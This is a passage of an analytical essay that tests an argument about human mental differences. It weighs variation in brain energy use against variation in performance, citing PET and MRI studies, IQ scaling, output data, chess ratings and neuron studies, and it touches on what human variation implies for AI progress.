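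Mental effort adds little to the brain's energy use, partly because the resting brain is already very active. About 70 percent of the energy used by grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's synapses, goes to signalling, and most of that signalling continues when a person has no task to do. The 5 percent is therefore the extra energy needed to turn one's attention to a task, and the resting total already includes most of the energy used in thinking.

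It makes more sense to count the brain's whole 20 watts than only the extra energy a task uses, because nobody can do the task without the background activity. Five percent of 20 watts is 1 watt, and the whole-brain studies imply anything from 0 to 2 watts. If we counted only this extra energy, two people doing the same task might differ severalfold, and premise 1 would have no support.

### The spread between healthy adults

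Studies usually report the spread between people as a coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the average. For *Intersubject Variability of Brain Glucose Metabolic Measurements in Young Normal Males* (1994), Wang, Volkow and colleagues scanned 50 healthy right-handed men of similar education at rest. The 34 men in their twenties averaged 39.5 micromoles of glucose per minute for each 100 grams of brain, with a range of 31.7 to 53.5 and a coefficient of variation of 12 percent. The 16 men in their thirties averaged 35.9, with a coefficient of variation of 8 percent.

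Oxygen use is another measure of the brain's energy use, because the brain gets nearly all its energy by burning glucose with oxygen. Coles, Fryer and colleagues (2006), in *Intersubject variability and reproducibility of 15O PET studies*, found a coefficient of variation of 12.8 percent in healthy people. Madsen, Lindberg and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility of cerebral blood flow, oxygen metabolism, and lactate and N-acetyl-aspartate concentrations*, found a larger spread using MRI on 26 young adults. They also rescanned the same people between an hour and several weeks later. *Fully Integrated PET/MR Imaging for the Assessment of the Relationship* reports repeated glucose scans of six brain networks.

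| Study | What the researchers measured | Variation between people | Variation within a person on retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, men in their twenties | Glucose, PET | 12% | Under 10% in earlier studies |
| Wang and colleagues, men in their thirties | Glucose, PET | 8% | Under 10% in earlier studies |
| Coles and colleagues | Oxygen, PET | 12.8% | About 5%, typical of the method |
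| Madsen and colleagues | Oxygen, MRI | 16 to 26%, depending on the session | 9% within an hour, 16 to 20% after 6 hours or more |
| *Fully Integrated PET/MR Imaging* | Glucose in six networks, PET | 15 to 25% | 14% |

Some of the variation between people is measurement error. If the errors are independent of the true values, the squares add up:

observed variation² = true variation² + error².

*Assessing the repeatability of absolute CMRO2, OEF and haemodynamic measurements* reports a retest variation of about 5.3 percent for PET oxygen measurements. Removing that from the 12.8 percent spread that Coles and colleagues found leaves a true spread of about 11.7 percent. The glucose figures are less certain. If Wang's scans had an error of 8 percent, the true spread would be about 9 percent for the men in their twenties, but error alone could explain all of the spread for the men in their thirties.

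The repeated MRI scans can also be used to estimate how much of the difference between people lasts. In 16 people whom Madsen and colleagues scanned 28 to 49 days apart, the correlation between the two oxygen measurements was about 0.54. Combining this correlation with the spread in each session gives a lasting difference between people of about 14 percent. That is close to the PET result, though with so few people it could easily be several points off. The rest of the observed spread came from errors and from changes within each person. The measurements gradually agreed less over longer intervals, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to changes in the body, since the scanner had not changed.

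Age explains little of the variation in these samples. The nine percent difference between Wang's two age groups was not statistically significant, although the older men used clearly less glucose in the left frontal cortex. Wang and colleagues also reviewed results from other PET centres and found no consistent fall in whole-brain glucose use with age. But Jamadar and colleagues describe gradual declines in healthy ageing, mainly in frontal and temporal regions, so a sample that included elderly people might vary more.

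Comparing results between laboratories would exaggerate the differences between people. The averages that Wang and colleagues collected ranged from 20 to 68 micromoles of glucose per 100 grams of brain tissue per minute, more than a threefold difference. Much of this difference came from the equipment. When one group scanned the same seven people on two machines, the sharper scanner gave an average of 46.4 and the blurrier one 30.0. Laboratories also used different constants to convert the tracer readings into glucose use, which alone could change the result by about 25 percent.

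### From grams of tissue to whole brains

Most of these figures are rates per 100 grams, so they leave out differences in brain size. If brain size has a standard deviation of about 10 percent and the rate per gram has one of about 12 percent, and the two vary independently, then total power has a standard deviation of

√(10² + 12²) ≈ 16 percent,

or about 3 watts for an average brain of 20 watts. About 95 percent of healthy adults would then fall between 14 and 26 watts. The true range may be narrower. Some of the studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed found higher rates per gram in women, whose brains are smaller on average, and in that case the two differences would partly cancel out.

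Blood flow to the brain varies more between people than the brain's energy use does. Duffy, Caldwell and colleagues (2025), in *Brain glucose extraction is fixed at 10% despite twofold variability*, measured flow with ultrasound in 75 healthy adults aged 21 to 41 and took blood samples from an artery and from the vein that drains the brain. Flow was below 500 millilitres a minute in the lowest tenth of people and above 1,000 in the highest tenth. Brains with less flow took a larger share of the oxygen in the blood, so oxygen use varied less between people than flow did. They did not take a significantly larger share of the glucose, so glucose use depended more on flow.

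Differences in glucose use can exaggerate differences in energy use, because some glucose breaks down without oxygen, which yields about 95 percent less energy per molecule. Duffy and colleagues found more of this oxygen-free breakdown in people with higher blood flow. Oxygen use is therefore a better guide to the brain's power use.

Their comparison has a statistical problem. Researchers calculate the brain's oxygen use by multiplying blood flow by the oxygen removed from the blood, so any error in measuring flow carries over into the result. In a reply to critics under the same title, Duffy, Caldwell and colleagues (2026) accept that flow and metabolic rate are mathematically linked, but argue that random errors are unlikely to have caused the correlations. Random errors can cause them, though, because overestimating someone's flow also raises their calculated energy use. Their stronger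 argument is that the oxygen and glucose calculations use the same flow figure, which makes the comparison between oxygen and glucose use less vulnerable to these errors.

Brain energy use typically differs by 10 to 20 percent between healthy adults, and can differ by nearly a factor of two at the extremes. "Hardly differs" is therefore too strong. Premise 1 is true only in the sense that nobody's brain uses several times as much energy as most other people's.

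### Neural efficiency

Whether even a modest spread in energy use matters depends partly on whether the most able people use the most energy. In 1988 the psychologist Richard Haier and his colleagues reported evidence that they use less. They gave PET scans to eight men working on Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test in which people work out which shape completes a pattern. The men with higher scores used less glucose, with correlations from −0.44 to −0.84 depending on the brain region. Haier proposed that more intelligent brains solve problems with less effort, which is now called the neural efficiency hypothesis.

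Eight people are too few to establish how strong such a relationship is. The correlation of −0.84 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to −0.97, and the correlation of −0.44 is compatible with no relationship. A study that reports many regions is also more likely to find a large correlation in at least one of them by chance.

Haier's group found a related effect of practice in 1992. Eight young men played the computer game Tetris during a PET scan, practised for four to eight weeks and then had a second scan. Their scores rose more than sevenfold, while glucose use fell in some regions of the cortex. A game score isn't a direct measure of mental work, but learning can evidently raise a person's useful work per joule a lot. *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap* describes the same pattern in other studies, where energy use was highest while people were learning a new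 skill and could fall to the resting level after training.

The people with higher scores in Haier's first study may have used less glucose only because the test was easier for them, perhaps through practice. In 1995 Gerald Larson, Haier and their colleagues addressed this by adjusting the difficulty of a memory task to each person. On the hard version, men with higher reasoning scores used more glucose than men with average scores. Aljoscha Neubauer and Andreas Fink reviewed the field in *Intelligence and neural efficiency* (2009) and concluded that the efficiency effect appears mainly on tasks of low or moderate difficulty, and mostly in frontal regions. On hard tasks it often reverses. One plausible explanation is that people who can still make progress keep working, while others give up.

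Many later studies used functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen, or recordings of the brain's electrical activity, neither of which measures energy in joules. Jamadar and colleagues note that researchers still don't fully understand how the functional MRI signal relates to glucose use. Less activation in one region also doesn't show that the whole brain uses less energy, because another region may be using more.

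Low energy use isn't always a sign of efficiency. Jamadar and colleagues report that falling glucose use in older people is associated with changes in memory and planning, and that in several brain diseases it falls before doctors can diagnose them. Among younger adults, those whose bodies respond less well to insulin also tend to have poorer working memory.

The neural efficiency hypothesis would help the argument from human differences but isn't necessary to it. If two people's energy use differed by 5 percent, the gap in their useful work per joule would differ from the gap in their performance by about 5 percent. It would be wider if the abler person used less energy and narrower if that person used more, as might happen on a hard task. Neither adjustment matters much if performance differs severalfold.

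### Brain size and IQ, in watts

Brain size gives better evidence on whether the brains of more able people use more energy, because researchers have measured it in far more people. In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) combined 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ.

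Earlier estimates varied widely. The first MRI study of healthy men reported 0.51, and a 2005 meta-analysis gave 0.33. Estimates depend on which studies researchers include and on whether they correct for samples with an unusually narrow range of ability. Pietschnig and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis under many combinations of reasonable choices. Their estimates ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three quarters were no higher than 0.26. They also found signs that selective publication had inflated the correlation somewhat.

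Better intelligence tests may give a stronger correlation. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* cites a reanalysis in which studies with better tests gave correlations of up to 0.39. A single large sample avoids some of the problems of combining studies, and *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports a correlation of 0.276 in one such sample of 18,426 middle-aged and older participants in UK Biobank, a British health database.

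A correlation of 0.24 means that people one standard deviation above average in IQ, or 15 points, have brains that are on average 0.24 standard deviations larger. If one standard deviation of brain volume is 10 percent, their brains are 2.4 percent larger. And if power is proportional to volume, the difference in watts is

0.24 × 0.10 × 20 watts ≈ 0.5 watts.

Using the lowest and highest correlations from Pietschnig and colleagues gives 0.2 and 0.7 watts. This estimate assumes that the relationship is a straight line and that larger brains use the same energy per gram as smaller ones. The second assumption is doubtful because larger brains might contain proportionally more white matter, the long-distance wiring, which uses less energy per gram. The calculation should also use the spread in brain volume within one sex, because men have substantially larger brains than women but the sexes differ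 little or not at all in average intelligence. If that spread were 8 percent instead of 10, the result would be about 0.4 watts.

The correlation between brain volume and IQ doesn't show that extra tissue causes higher scores. Even if extra tissue does raise scores, a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6 percent of the variance in IQ, so people with the same brain volume still differ widely in IQ.

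Using the full range of brain power gives a more cautious test of premise 1. Suppose one person does ten times as much useful mental work as another, with a brain that uses 26 watts rather than 14. The better performer still gets more than five times as much work from each joule. But if the difference in performance were only 50 percent, energy use could account for all of it. How much premise 1 supports the argument therefore depends on the size of the differences in performance.

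## How much mental performance differs, and on what scale

The power consumption of healthy adult brains has a standard deviation of about 16 percent. For premise 2 to support the argument, mental performance has to vary much more than that, and comparing the two requires measuring performance on a ratio scale, as watts do for power. Zero watts means no power at all, so 20 watts is twice 10. Celsius isn't a ratio scale because its zero is only the freezing point of water, so 20 °C isn't twice as hot as 10 °C.

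### Why IQ can't give an efficiency ratio

IQ has no true zero. Test makers give a test to a large sample, rank the results and convert each rank into a score so that the scores form a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About one person in 44 scores below 70, and about one in 260 scores above 140. The scores measure how rare each result is, so we can't use them to work out how much more thinking a person who scores 140 can do than one who scores 70.

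The average IQ of 100 and the standard deviation of 15 are conventions. If test makers had chosen an average of 1,000 and kept the same standard deviation, the same two people would score 970 and 1,040, and the ratio between their scores would fall from 2 to 1.07. Their brains would be the same, so neither ratio measures how much more efficient one person's mental software is than the other's.

The ranks also become unreliable at the top. According to the reference page *IQ classification*, most tests don't go above 160, a score that about one person in 33,000 reaches. The page also cites a finding that a quarter of people score 10 points higher or lower on a different test.

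### Wechsler's ratios

David Wechsler, a psychologist who later designed widely used intelligence tests, tried to express human differences as ratios. For *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935), he collected about ninety studies, most covering hundreds or thousands of people. For each trait, he compared the 2nd person in every thousand with the 999th, leaving out the most extreme person at each end. Stephenson's 1936 review, also titled *The Range of Human Capacities*, listed some of the results.

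| Trait | Ratio between the extremes | Does the scale have a true zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 | No |
| Height | 1.28 | Yes |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 | Yes |
| High jump | 2.02 | Yes |
| IQ | 2.30 | No |
| Body weight | 2.44 | Yes |
| Card sorting | 2.50 | Yes |
| Learning, on a substitution test | 3.81 | Depends on the scoring |

Two of these ratios mean little because they depend on the choice of scale. The body temperature ratio is 1.04 in Celsius or Fahrenheit but below 1.01 in kelvin, which starts at absolute zero. IQ ratios are also arbitrary, as already described. On today's scale the same two ranks fall at about 56 and 145, and their ratio of 2.6 follows entirely from setting the mean at 100 and the standard deviation at 15.

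Card sorting is a better test because it has natural units, and the best sorters were only 2.5 times as good as the worst. The argument from human differences compares the best performer with a typical one, and that gap is smaller. If the typical sorter is midway between the extremes, the best is about 1.4 to 1.6 times as good as the typical one.

Stephenson objected that Wechsler could have found much larger ratios elsewhere. On an intelligence test that University College London gave its applicants, the 2nd and 999th people in a thousand scored 50 and 400, a ratio of 8. Stephenson thought a wide enough range of people would push the ratio into the hundreds. He was right, but this is a weakness of using ratios. The ratio grows without limit as the lowest score approaches zero, so adding or removing a few easy questions can change it enormously.

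According to Stephenson, Wechsler thought that a genius has only slightly more capacity than a merely superior person, but that this slight difference leads to a vast difference in output.

Even the word "capacity" overstates what an IQ test measures. In Genetics and Human Agency's *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, the psychologist Eric Turkheimer points out that the capacity of a car's boot is what it could hold, whereas an IQ test measures what a person can do now. Premise 3 requires separating a brain's design from what it has learned, and a test of present ability mixes the two.

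### Ten bits a second

Information theory provides a unit, the bit, that works for any task. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, and choosing correctly among *N* equally likely options takes log₂ *N* bits. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) compared human activities in bits and concluded that people operate at about 10 bits a second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes this rate as the uncertainty about a task's outcome that a person can remove each second.

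An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit of information, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Small variations in how hard the typist strikes the keys don't count, because they don't change the text.

Champions work at similar rates. A shuffled deck of 52 cards can be in about 2²²⁶ orders, and a record holder memorised one in 12.74 seconds, or 17.7 bits a second. Another memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or 4.9 bits a second. A blindfolded solver of Rubik's cube took in 65 bits during 5.5 seconds of inspection, or 11.8 bits a second. (Zheng and Meister's preprint gives the number of cube positions as 4.3 × 10¹⁶, which would be 55 bits, but the correct number is 4.3 × 10¹⁹, and 65 bits is right.)

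Two of the video-game figures are less consistent. For StarCraft, a fast strategy game, Zheng and Meister give both 10 and 16.7 bits a second. For Tetris they give 7, but they also allow 36 placements per piece (5.2 bits) and 3 to 4 pieces a second, which works out to 16 to 21 bits a second.

The list runs from 4.9 to 50 bits a second, partly because the estimates count different things. Zheng and Meister put listening to a talk at about 13 bits a second but speech at 39. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) gives about 39 bits a second for speech when analysing its sounds and about 13 when analysing its words.

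These figures are weaker evidence against premise 2 than they first seem. A champion and a typist may both work at about 10 bits a second, but that doesn't show that people differ very little, because most of the figures compare different tasks and many come from experts. They don't compare an expert with an ordinary person at the same task. Someone who needed ten minutes to memorize a shuffled deck would work at 0.4 bits a second, 47 times slower than the record holder.

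Zheng and Meister are also trying to explain a much larger gap, between the 10 bits a second of behaviour and the roughly one billion bits a second entering the senses. They call a tenfold discrepancy "nothing dramatic" next to that factor of 100 million. But a tenfold difference between two people would be a very strong result for the argument from human differences.

The scope of the limit is also disputed. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an objection by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who say the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they believe carries most of a person's information.

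Even for deliberate thought, bits per second don't measure useful work. A mathematician typing out a new proof and a secretary copying it produce the same characters, perhaps at the same speed. The mathematician did much more mental work beforehand, which bits per second don't count.

### Output at work

Paid work offers a more direct measure, since employers can count finished items. *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) compiles data on how much employees in the same job produce. It corrects for measurement error, which exaggerates the spread, and for the screening out of weak applicants before hiring, which hides some of it. The standard deviation of output was about 19 percent of the average in simple jobs, 32 percent in jobs of medium complexity and 48 percent in complex ones. Output in sales jobs, which were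 treated separately, varied considerably more.

If output follows a bell curve, these percentages imply the following ratios.

| Job complexity | Standard deviation of output | Worker one standard deviation above average, compared with one below | Worker at the edge of the top 1%, compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19% | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |
| Medium | 32% | 1.9 times | 1.7 times |
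| High | 48% | 2.8 times | 2.1 times |

For the complex jobs, a log-normal curve is more plausible than a bell curve, which would give about 2 percent of workers negative output. A log-normal curve never falls below zero and has a longer upper tail. With the same average and standard deviation, it implies that a worker at the edge of the top 1 percent produces 2.9 times as much as the typical worker.

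In simple jobs, people's output varies about as much as their brains' energy use does, so premise 2 is false there. The premise has some support in complex jobs, but a worker in the top 1% produces two or three times as much as a typical worker, well short of an order of magnitude more. Effort, health and experience account for some of that gap.

### Papers, prizes and start-ups

Much larger differences appear in work where one person's output has no obvious ceiling. In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) studied 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes in 198 groups to see whether achievement in each group followed a bell curve or a power law. Under a power law, doubling the level of achievement always divides the number of people who reach it by the same factor, so very high achievers are much more common than under a bell curve.

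O'Boyle and Aguinis's largest study counted papers in the top five journals of 54 fields between 2000 and mid-2009. In agriculture, 25,006 authors averaged 1.91 papers. A bell curve would put about 35 of them above 9.5 papers, but 460 had ten or more. Among 3,313 Grammy nominees, a bell curve would put 5 above ten nominations, but there were 64. In the US House of Representatives, it would put at most 13 members above 13 terms, but there were 173. These bell-curve figures are about right for the averages and spreads the two report.

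The power law fitted better than the bell curve in all 54 academic fields, but the bell curve was easy to beat. With the agriculture figures, it would give nearly a quarter of researchers fewer than zero papers. The power law also fitted poorly, with an average misfit across the fields of 23,888 on a chi-square measure, where a good model scores close to the number of categories in the data. Among politicians, the bell curve fitted better in 11 of 42 groups. These tests are good evidence against a bell curve in these groups but weak evidence for a power law, since they didn't include alternatives such as the log-normal curve.

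Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, argued that the extreme skew may come from the measures used. They set out seven criteria that a measure must meet before anyone can infer the distribution of job performance from it. The first is that it must reflect behaviour. A Grammy nomination depends on other people's votes, and a politician's tenth term depends partly on a safe seat.

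The agriculture sample is also limited to researchers who had published at least one paper in a leading journal. Because it leaves out everyone who tried and failed to do so, we can't tell from it how far the top authors stand above a typical researcher.

Luck alone would not explain the long tail if all the agriculture authors were equally able and had the same chance of publishing another paper after each one. To match the average of 1.91 papers, that chance would have to be about 48 percent. The share of authors reaching ten papers would then be 0.476⁹, or about 0.13 percent, which is 32 people. The actual number was 460. Either the authors differed from the start, or early success made later success easier by bringing them grants, assistants and better jobs. We can't tell which from the counts.

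In a later paper, *Star Performers in Twenty-First Century Organizations*, the same two researchers (Aguinis and O'Boyle, 2014) attribute the long tail and the emergence of stars to changes in the nature of work. They define stars by their share of output, not by any mental trait. A singer can reach a few thousand people in a concert hall, but millions with a recording contract. If new technology can multiply someone's output a thousandfold without changing their brain, a thousandfold difference in output between two people needn't mean a similar difference between their brains.

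Business and publishing have the most extreme figures. Daniel and Todd report in *How much does performance differ between people?* that 0.5 percent of the companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator account for more than two thirds of the total value. The average company in that 0.5 percent is therefore worth at least 400 times the average of the rest. Among successful authors, the top 1 percent stayed on the New York Times bestseller list more than 25 times as long as the median author. But performance in many ordinary jobs has thin tails, according to 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021). Achievements can differ by orders of magnitude, but mostly where markets, votes or reputation affect how work is rewarded.

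### Chess ratings as odds

Chess avoids some of these problems because the players face each other with the same pieces. The Elo rating system gives each player a number that predicts results. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 400 points gives 0.91.

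The AI Impacts survey *The range of human intelligence* gives human chess ratings from about 800 for a beginner to 2,800 for a world champion. The Elo formula predicts results using only the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave its predictions unchanged. The ratio between two ratings therefore doesn't show that the champion is 3.5 times as good as the beginner.

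The odds implied by the ratings do have a true zero. Each additional 400 points between two players multiplies the odds by ten, so a 2,000-point gap implies odds of 100,000 to 1. This figure comes from linking many smaller gaps between players who do play each other. Nobody has checked it by having beginners play champions hundreds of thousands of times.

Odds of 100,000 to 1 do not by themselves establish the difference of several orders of magnitude that premise 2 needs, because odds depend on the length of the contest. Suppose one chess player wins 76 percent of games against another, with no draws, which is odds of about 3 to 1. In a match of eleven games, the same player wins 97 percent of the time, or odds of about 34 to 1, though neither player's skill has changed. Odds measure how reliably one player beats another, and a small advantage can make winning very reliable if the contest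 is long enough.

### A narrow band or a wide one?

Forecasters have argued over whether human minds span a narrow or a wide range of possible ability. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes Yudkowsky's view that the "village idiot" and Einstein are almost side by side on the scale of possible minds. The usual argument for this view is that all human brains have nearly the same design. On this view, people think the range is wide only because they spend their lives comparing themselves with other people.

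AI Impacts argues that the range of human ability is large compared with the range below it. For most tasks, some people can hardly perform at all and others perform at every level up to the world's best. Specialists can also differ widely. William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive ones, who were also the most numerous. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. AI Impacts also mentions claims of a tenfold range among programmers but notes that people dispute them.

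Athletics suggests that similar bodies can perform quite differently. The fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile. Machines have also taken a long time to cross the human range in some games. Chess programs, for example, took roughly forty years to rise from a modest club rating to the world champion's. AI Impacts concedes that most of the cases it compiled are board games. It compiled them before today's language models, so they provide little evidence about how fast a general system would cross the range.

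The disagreement is partly about which scale to use. AI Impacts infers from tenfold differences that the range from mediocre to genius is many times larger than the range below mediocre. If a mediocre researcher produces 1 unit and the best produces 10, the best is 9 units above the mediocre one, who is only 1 unit above zero. On a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies output by ten, the same data make the human range look narrow, because the best is one step above the mediocre researcher and zero is infinitely far below.

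Yudkowsky's picture is also more about design than output. It is meant to suggest how much engineering would take an AI from one point to the other, and two designs can be very similar even if one produces ten times as much. AI Impacts adds that breaking a random part of a machine often makes it work much worse, but this doesn't show that the machine was easy to build or would be easy to improve. It therefore concludes that we can't learn much about AI progress from human variation until we know what causes that variation.

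The narrow-band picture fits poorly with the argument from human differences. If Einstein's brain was only slightly better than a typical one, comparing the two shows only a slight shortfall in the typical brain. Yudkowsky's own figure of less than 1 percent would therefore need other support.

### The case of John von Neumann

Someone defending premise 2 might cite John von Neumann (1903–1957), who contributed to quantum mechanics, game theory and the design of early computers. They might say that he was orders of magnitude more productive than an ordinary person, with a brain that used the same 20 watts. This claim could mean several things.

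One way to compare von Neumann with other mathematicians is to count papers. He wrote about 150, while the 3,972 mathematicians in O'Boyle and Aguinis's data averaged 1.45, a ratio of about 100, or two orders of magnitude. But his count covers a whole career and every journal, while theirs covers nine and a half years and five journals. A mathematician who published 15 papers over a career would be only one order of magnitude behind him.

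The claim might instead mean that he thought a hundred times faster, finishing in one minute what took a colleague a hundred. Stories about his speed at mental arithmetic are common, but no published study appears to have timed him and his colleagues on the same problems. IQ scores can't replace such timings, since the tests stop at 160 and would give only a rank.

Perhaps he solved problems that others could not. The ratio of his output to theirs is then undefined, because their output is zero. Most people have never proved a new theorem, so by this measure nearly every professional mathematician is infinitely more productive than they are.

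Finally, one could add up the value of von Neumann's discoveries, but that value depends on what would have happened without him. If someone else would have found a result a year later, he gave the world one extra year's use of it, although he receives credit for the whole discovery. In a close race, a mathematician who is 1 percent faster can take nearly all the credit.

His record is strong evidence that he was exceptional, but nobody has used it to calculate mental work per joule. The nearest measurements are the start-up and bestseller figures from Daniel and Todd, which describe companies and books.

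### A hundred correct steps

Wechsler suggested that slight differences in capacity can produce vast differences in output, which is easy to check with arithmetic. Suppose a task, such as a long proof, has *n* steps, and a single mistake ruins the result. If a person gets each step right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent, the attempt succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. Suppose one person gets 99 percent of steps right and another gets 95 percent.

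| Steps in the task | Success at 99% per step | Success at 95% per step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 1.04 |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| 50 | 61% | 7.7% | 7.9 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | 62 |
| 200 | 13% | 0.0035% | 3,800 |

At 100 steps, the first person succeeds 62 times as often as the second, although they differ by only 4 percentage points on each step. The ratio is even larger for longer tasks. This could help explain why Hunter and colleagues found a larger spread in more complex jobs.

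Multiplying abilities together has a similar effect. If a discovery depends on ten separate skills and its value is proportional to each of them, someone 26 percent better at every one will make a discovery ten times as valuable, since 1.26¹⁰ is about 10.

The difference in the 100-step example could also be considered large, because the second person makes five times as many mistakes. Whether accuracy or error rate is the better measure depends on how much extra work it would take to eliminate the difference.

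If the second person can recognise failure only at the end and has to start again each time, one success takes 169 attempts on average, compared with 2.7 for the first person. The first person then does the full 62 times as much useful work per operation. If the second person instead does every step three times and takes the majority answer, the error rate per step falls from 5 percent to about 0.7 percent, and the task succeeds 48 percent of the time. Counting the repeated steps, the second person then needs only 2.3 times as many steps per success as the first. If both people notice each mistake immediately and redo only that step, the second person needs about 105 steps and the first about 101, a ratio of 1.04.

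So the same two brains could differ in software efficiency by a factor of 62, 2.3 or 1.04. But repeating a task and voting among the answers works only if the mistakes are independent. A student who has misunderstood fractions will make the same mistake three times in a row, so voting won't help.

This weakens the inference from varied output to inefficient software without overturning it. If useful work means finished tasks, *s* still differs by a factor of 62, but that factor is a poor measure of how much the underlying process could improve. If it means correct steps, the less accurate person reaches 96 percent of the better one's performance. The remaining 4 percent gap is smaller than the ordinary differences in energy use between brains, so premise 1 could no longer rule out energy use as the explanation.

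Amplification would also help an AI system. If it reasoned much as people do but made slightly fewer mistakes or checked its work more often, it could finish many more long tasks with the same amount of energy.

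## Whether the differences come from wiring, cells or learning

A reader commenting on *Brain Efficiency* cited von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan, a largely self-taught Indian mathematician, as evidence for "algorithms evolution knows not". The reader reasoned that both men had ordinary human hardware, so they were almost certainly running a better algorithm. This is premise 3 of the argument from human differences, and the reader's only evidence for it was the men's achievements. The two men might instead have had more efficient cells, and so a higher *h*, or have learned different things.

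### Neurons from the operating theatre

Surgeons treating epilepsy or a tumour deep in the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, often have to remove healthy cortex to reach the problem area, which gives researchers a rare chance to study living human neurons. Goriounova, Heyer and colleagues (2018), in *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence*, used such tissue from 46 patients who had taken an IQ test shortly before surgery. They kept slices alive, recorded spikes from pyramidal neurons (the main type in the cortex) and traced the cells' dendrites.

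Patients with higher IQs had neurons with longer and more branched dendrites, and their spikes rose faster. The difference in speed was clearest when a neuron was firing 20 to 40 times a second. At those rates, spikes in neurons from patients with IQs above 100 rose at 84 percent of the speed of the first spike, compared with 74 percent for the other patients. These differences might matter because, in computer models of the traced cells, the larger neurons could time their spikes to follow an input that changed 400 to 500 times a second, while the smaller ones managed about 200.

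Goriounova and colleagues traced neurons from only 25 patients, typically two each, so the correlation of 0.51 between dendritic length and IQ is compatible with a true value from about 0.14 to 0.75. The patients' average IQ was about 90, and 41 of the 46 in the whole study were taking drugs for epilepsy. Some of these drugs, such as carbamazepine, block the sodium channels that produce spikes. The slices spent an hour in drug-free fluid before the recordings, which probably removed much of the drug, but years of treatment could still affect both a patient's neurons and test score. However, the researchers found no link between their measurements and the patients' age or history of illness, and the tissue looked normal under the microscope.

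Heyer, Wilbers and colleagues, from the same Amsterdam laboratory, later compared the two sides of the brain in *Expansion of cortical layers 2 and 3 in human left temporal cortex*, using tissue from 59 patients. On the left side, which does more of the language processing, patients with higher verbal IQs had longer dendrites, faster spikes and a thicker band of cortex where these cells lie. On the right, none of these relationships was statistically significant. But each test had only 9 to 16 people and could easily miss a real relationship, so these results don't show that the two sides differ.

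The later study is also not an independent replication of the first. Both traced neurons from 25 people, 72 neurons in the first study and 71 in the second, so many of the patients were probably the same. A thesis from the laboratory, *Genes, neurons and cortical architecture supporting human cognitive ability*, describes the later work as an extension of the earlier findings.

### Scans of healthy people

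Brain scans allow much larger samples but show less detail. In *Diffusion markers of dendritic density and arborization in gray matter predict differences*, Genç, Fraenz and colleagues (2018) used a type of MRI that tracks the movement of water through tissue to estimate how densely dendrites and axons fill the cortex and how widely their directions spread, which indicates branching. In two samples of healthy adults, people with higher scores on a pattern-completion test had slightly less dense and less branched tissue. Genç and colleagues explain this by pruning, in which the maturing brain removes about half its synapses. A sparser network may separate signals from noise better.

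This seems to contradict the surgical result. Goriounova and colleagues suggested that both results could hold if larger neurons are further apart, and Heyer and colleagues found that thicker cortex had larger cells and fewer of them per cubic millimetre. But longer dendrites would fill much of the extra space. Genç and colleagues also interpret their result to mean that high scorers have smaller, less branched dendrites, so the conflict remains.

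Brito, Cabeen and Laidlaw (2025), in *General Microstructure Factor Analysis of Diffusion MRI in Gray-Matter Predicts Cognitive Scores*, analysed data from about 1,000 people in the Human Connectome Project, also the source of Genç's second sample. They gave each person one overall score for density and one for branching. Neither score was significantly related to any of seven cognitive tests. A third measure, the share of the signal from free fluid, correlated at about 0.15 with reading and vocabulary. This is only a partial failure to replicate Genç, because none of the seven was a pattern-completion test.

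| Study | People | Physical measure | Variance in test scores explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goriounova and colleagues | 25 | Dendritic length | 26% |
| Goriounova and colleagues | 31 | Spike speed during rapid firing | 21% |
| Heyer and colleagues, left side | 13 | Dendritic length | 39% |
| Heyer and colleagues, right side | 9 | Dendritic length | 9%, not significant |
| Heyer and colleagues, left side | 10 | Spike speed during rapid firing | 60% |
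| Heyer and colleagues, right side | 16 | Spike speed during rapid firing | 20%, not significant |
| Genç and colleagues | 259, then 498 | Density of dendrites and axons | 1.7%, then 1.0% |
| Genç and colleagues | 259, then 498 | Spread of their directions | 4.4%, then 2.3% |
| Brito and colleagues | About 1,000 | Overall density and spread | No significant link |

The largest percentages come from the smallest samples. In a sample of 10 people, a correlation has to explain about 40 percent of the variance to be statistically significant, so a significant result is likely to be an overestimate. Scans, by contrast, measure cells less directly than a microscope does, which would make a real relationship look weaker. The true share could be almost anywhere between the surgical figures and the scanning ones.

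Connections between brain regions may predict more of the variance in intelligence. According to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, patterns of activity shared between regions at rest predicted 20 percent of it among 884 young adults. In one study of 296 people, a different measure of brain structure predicted 40 percent. The review warns that these results need replicating.

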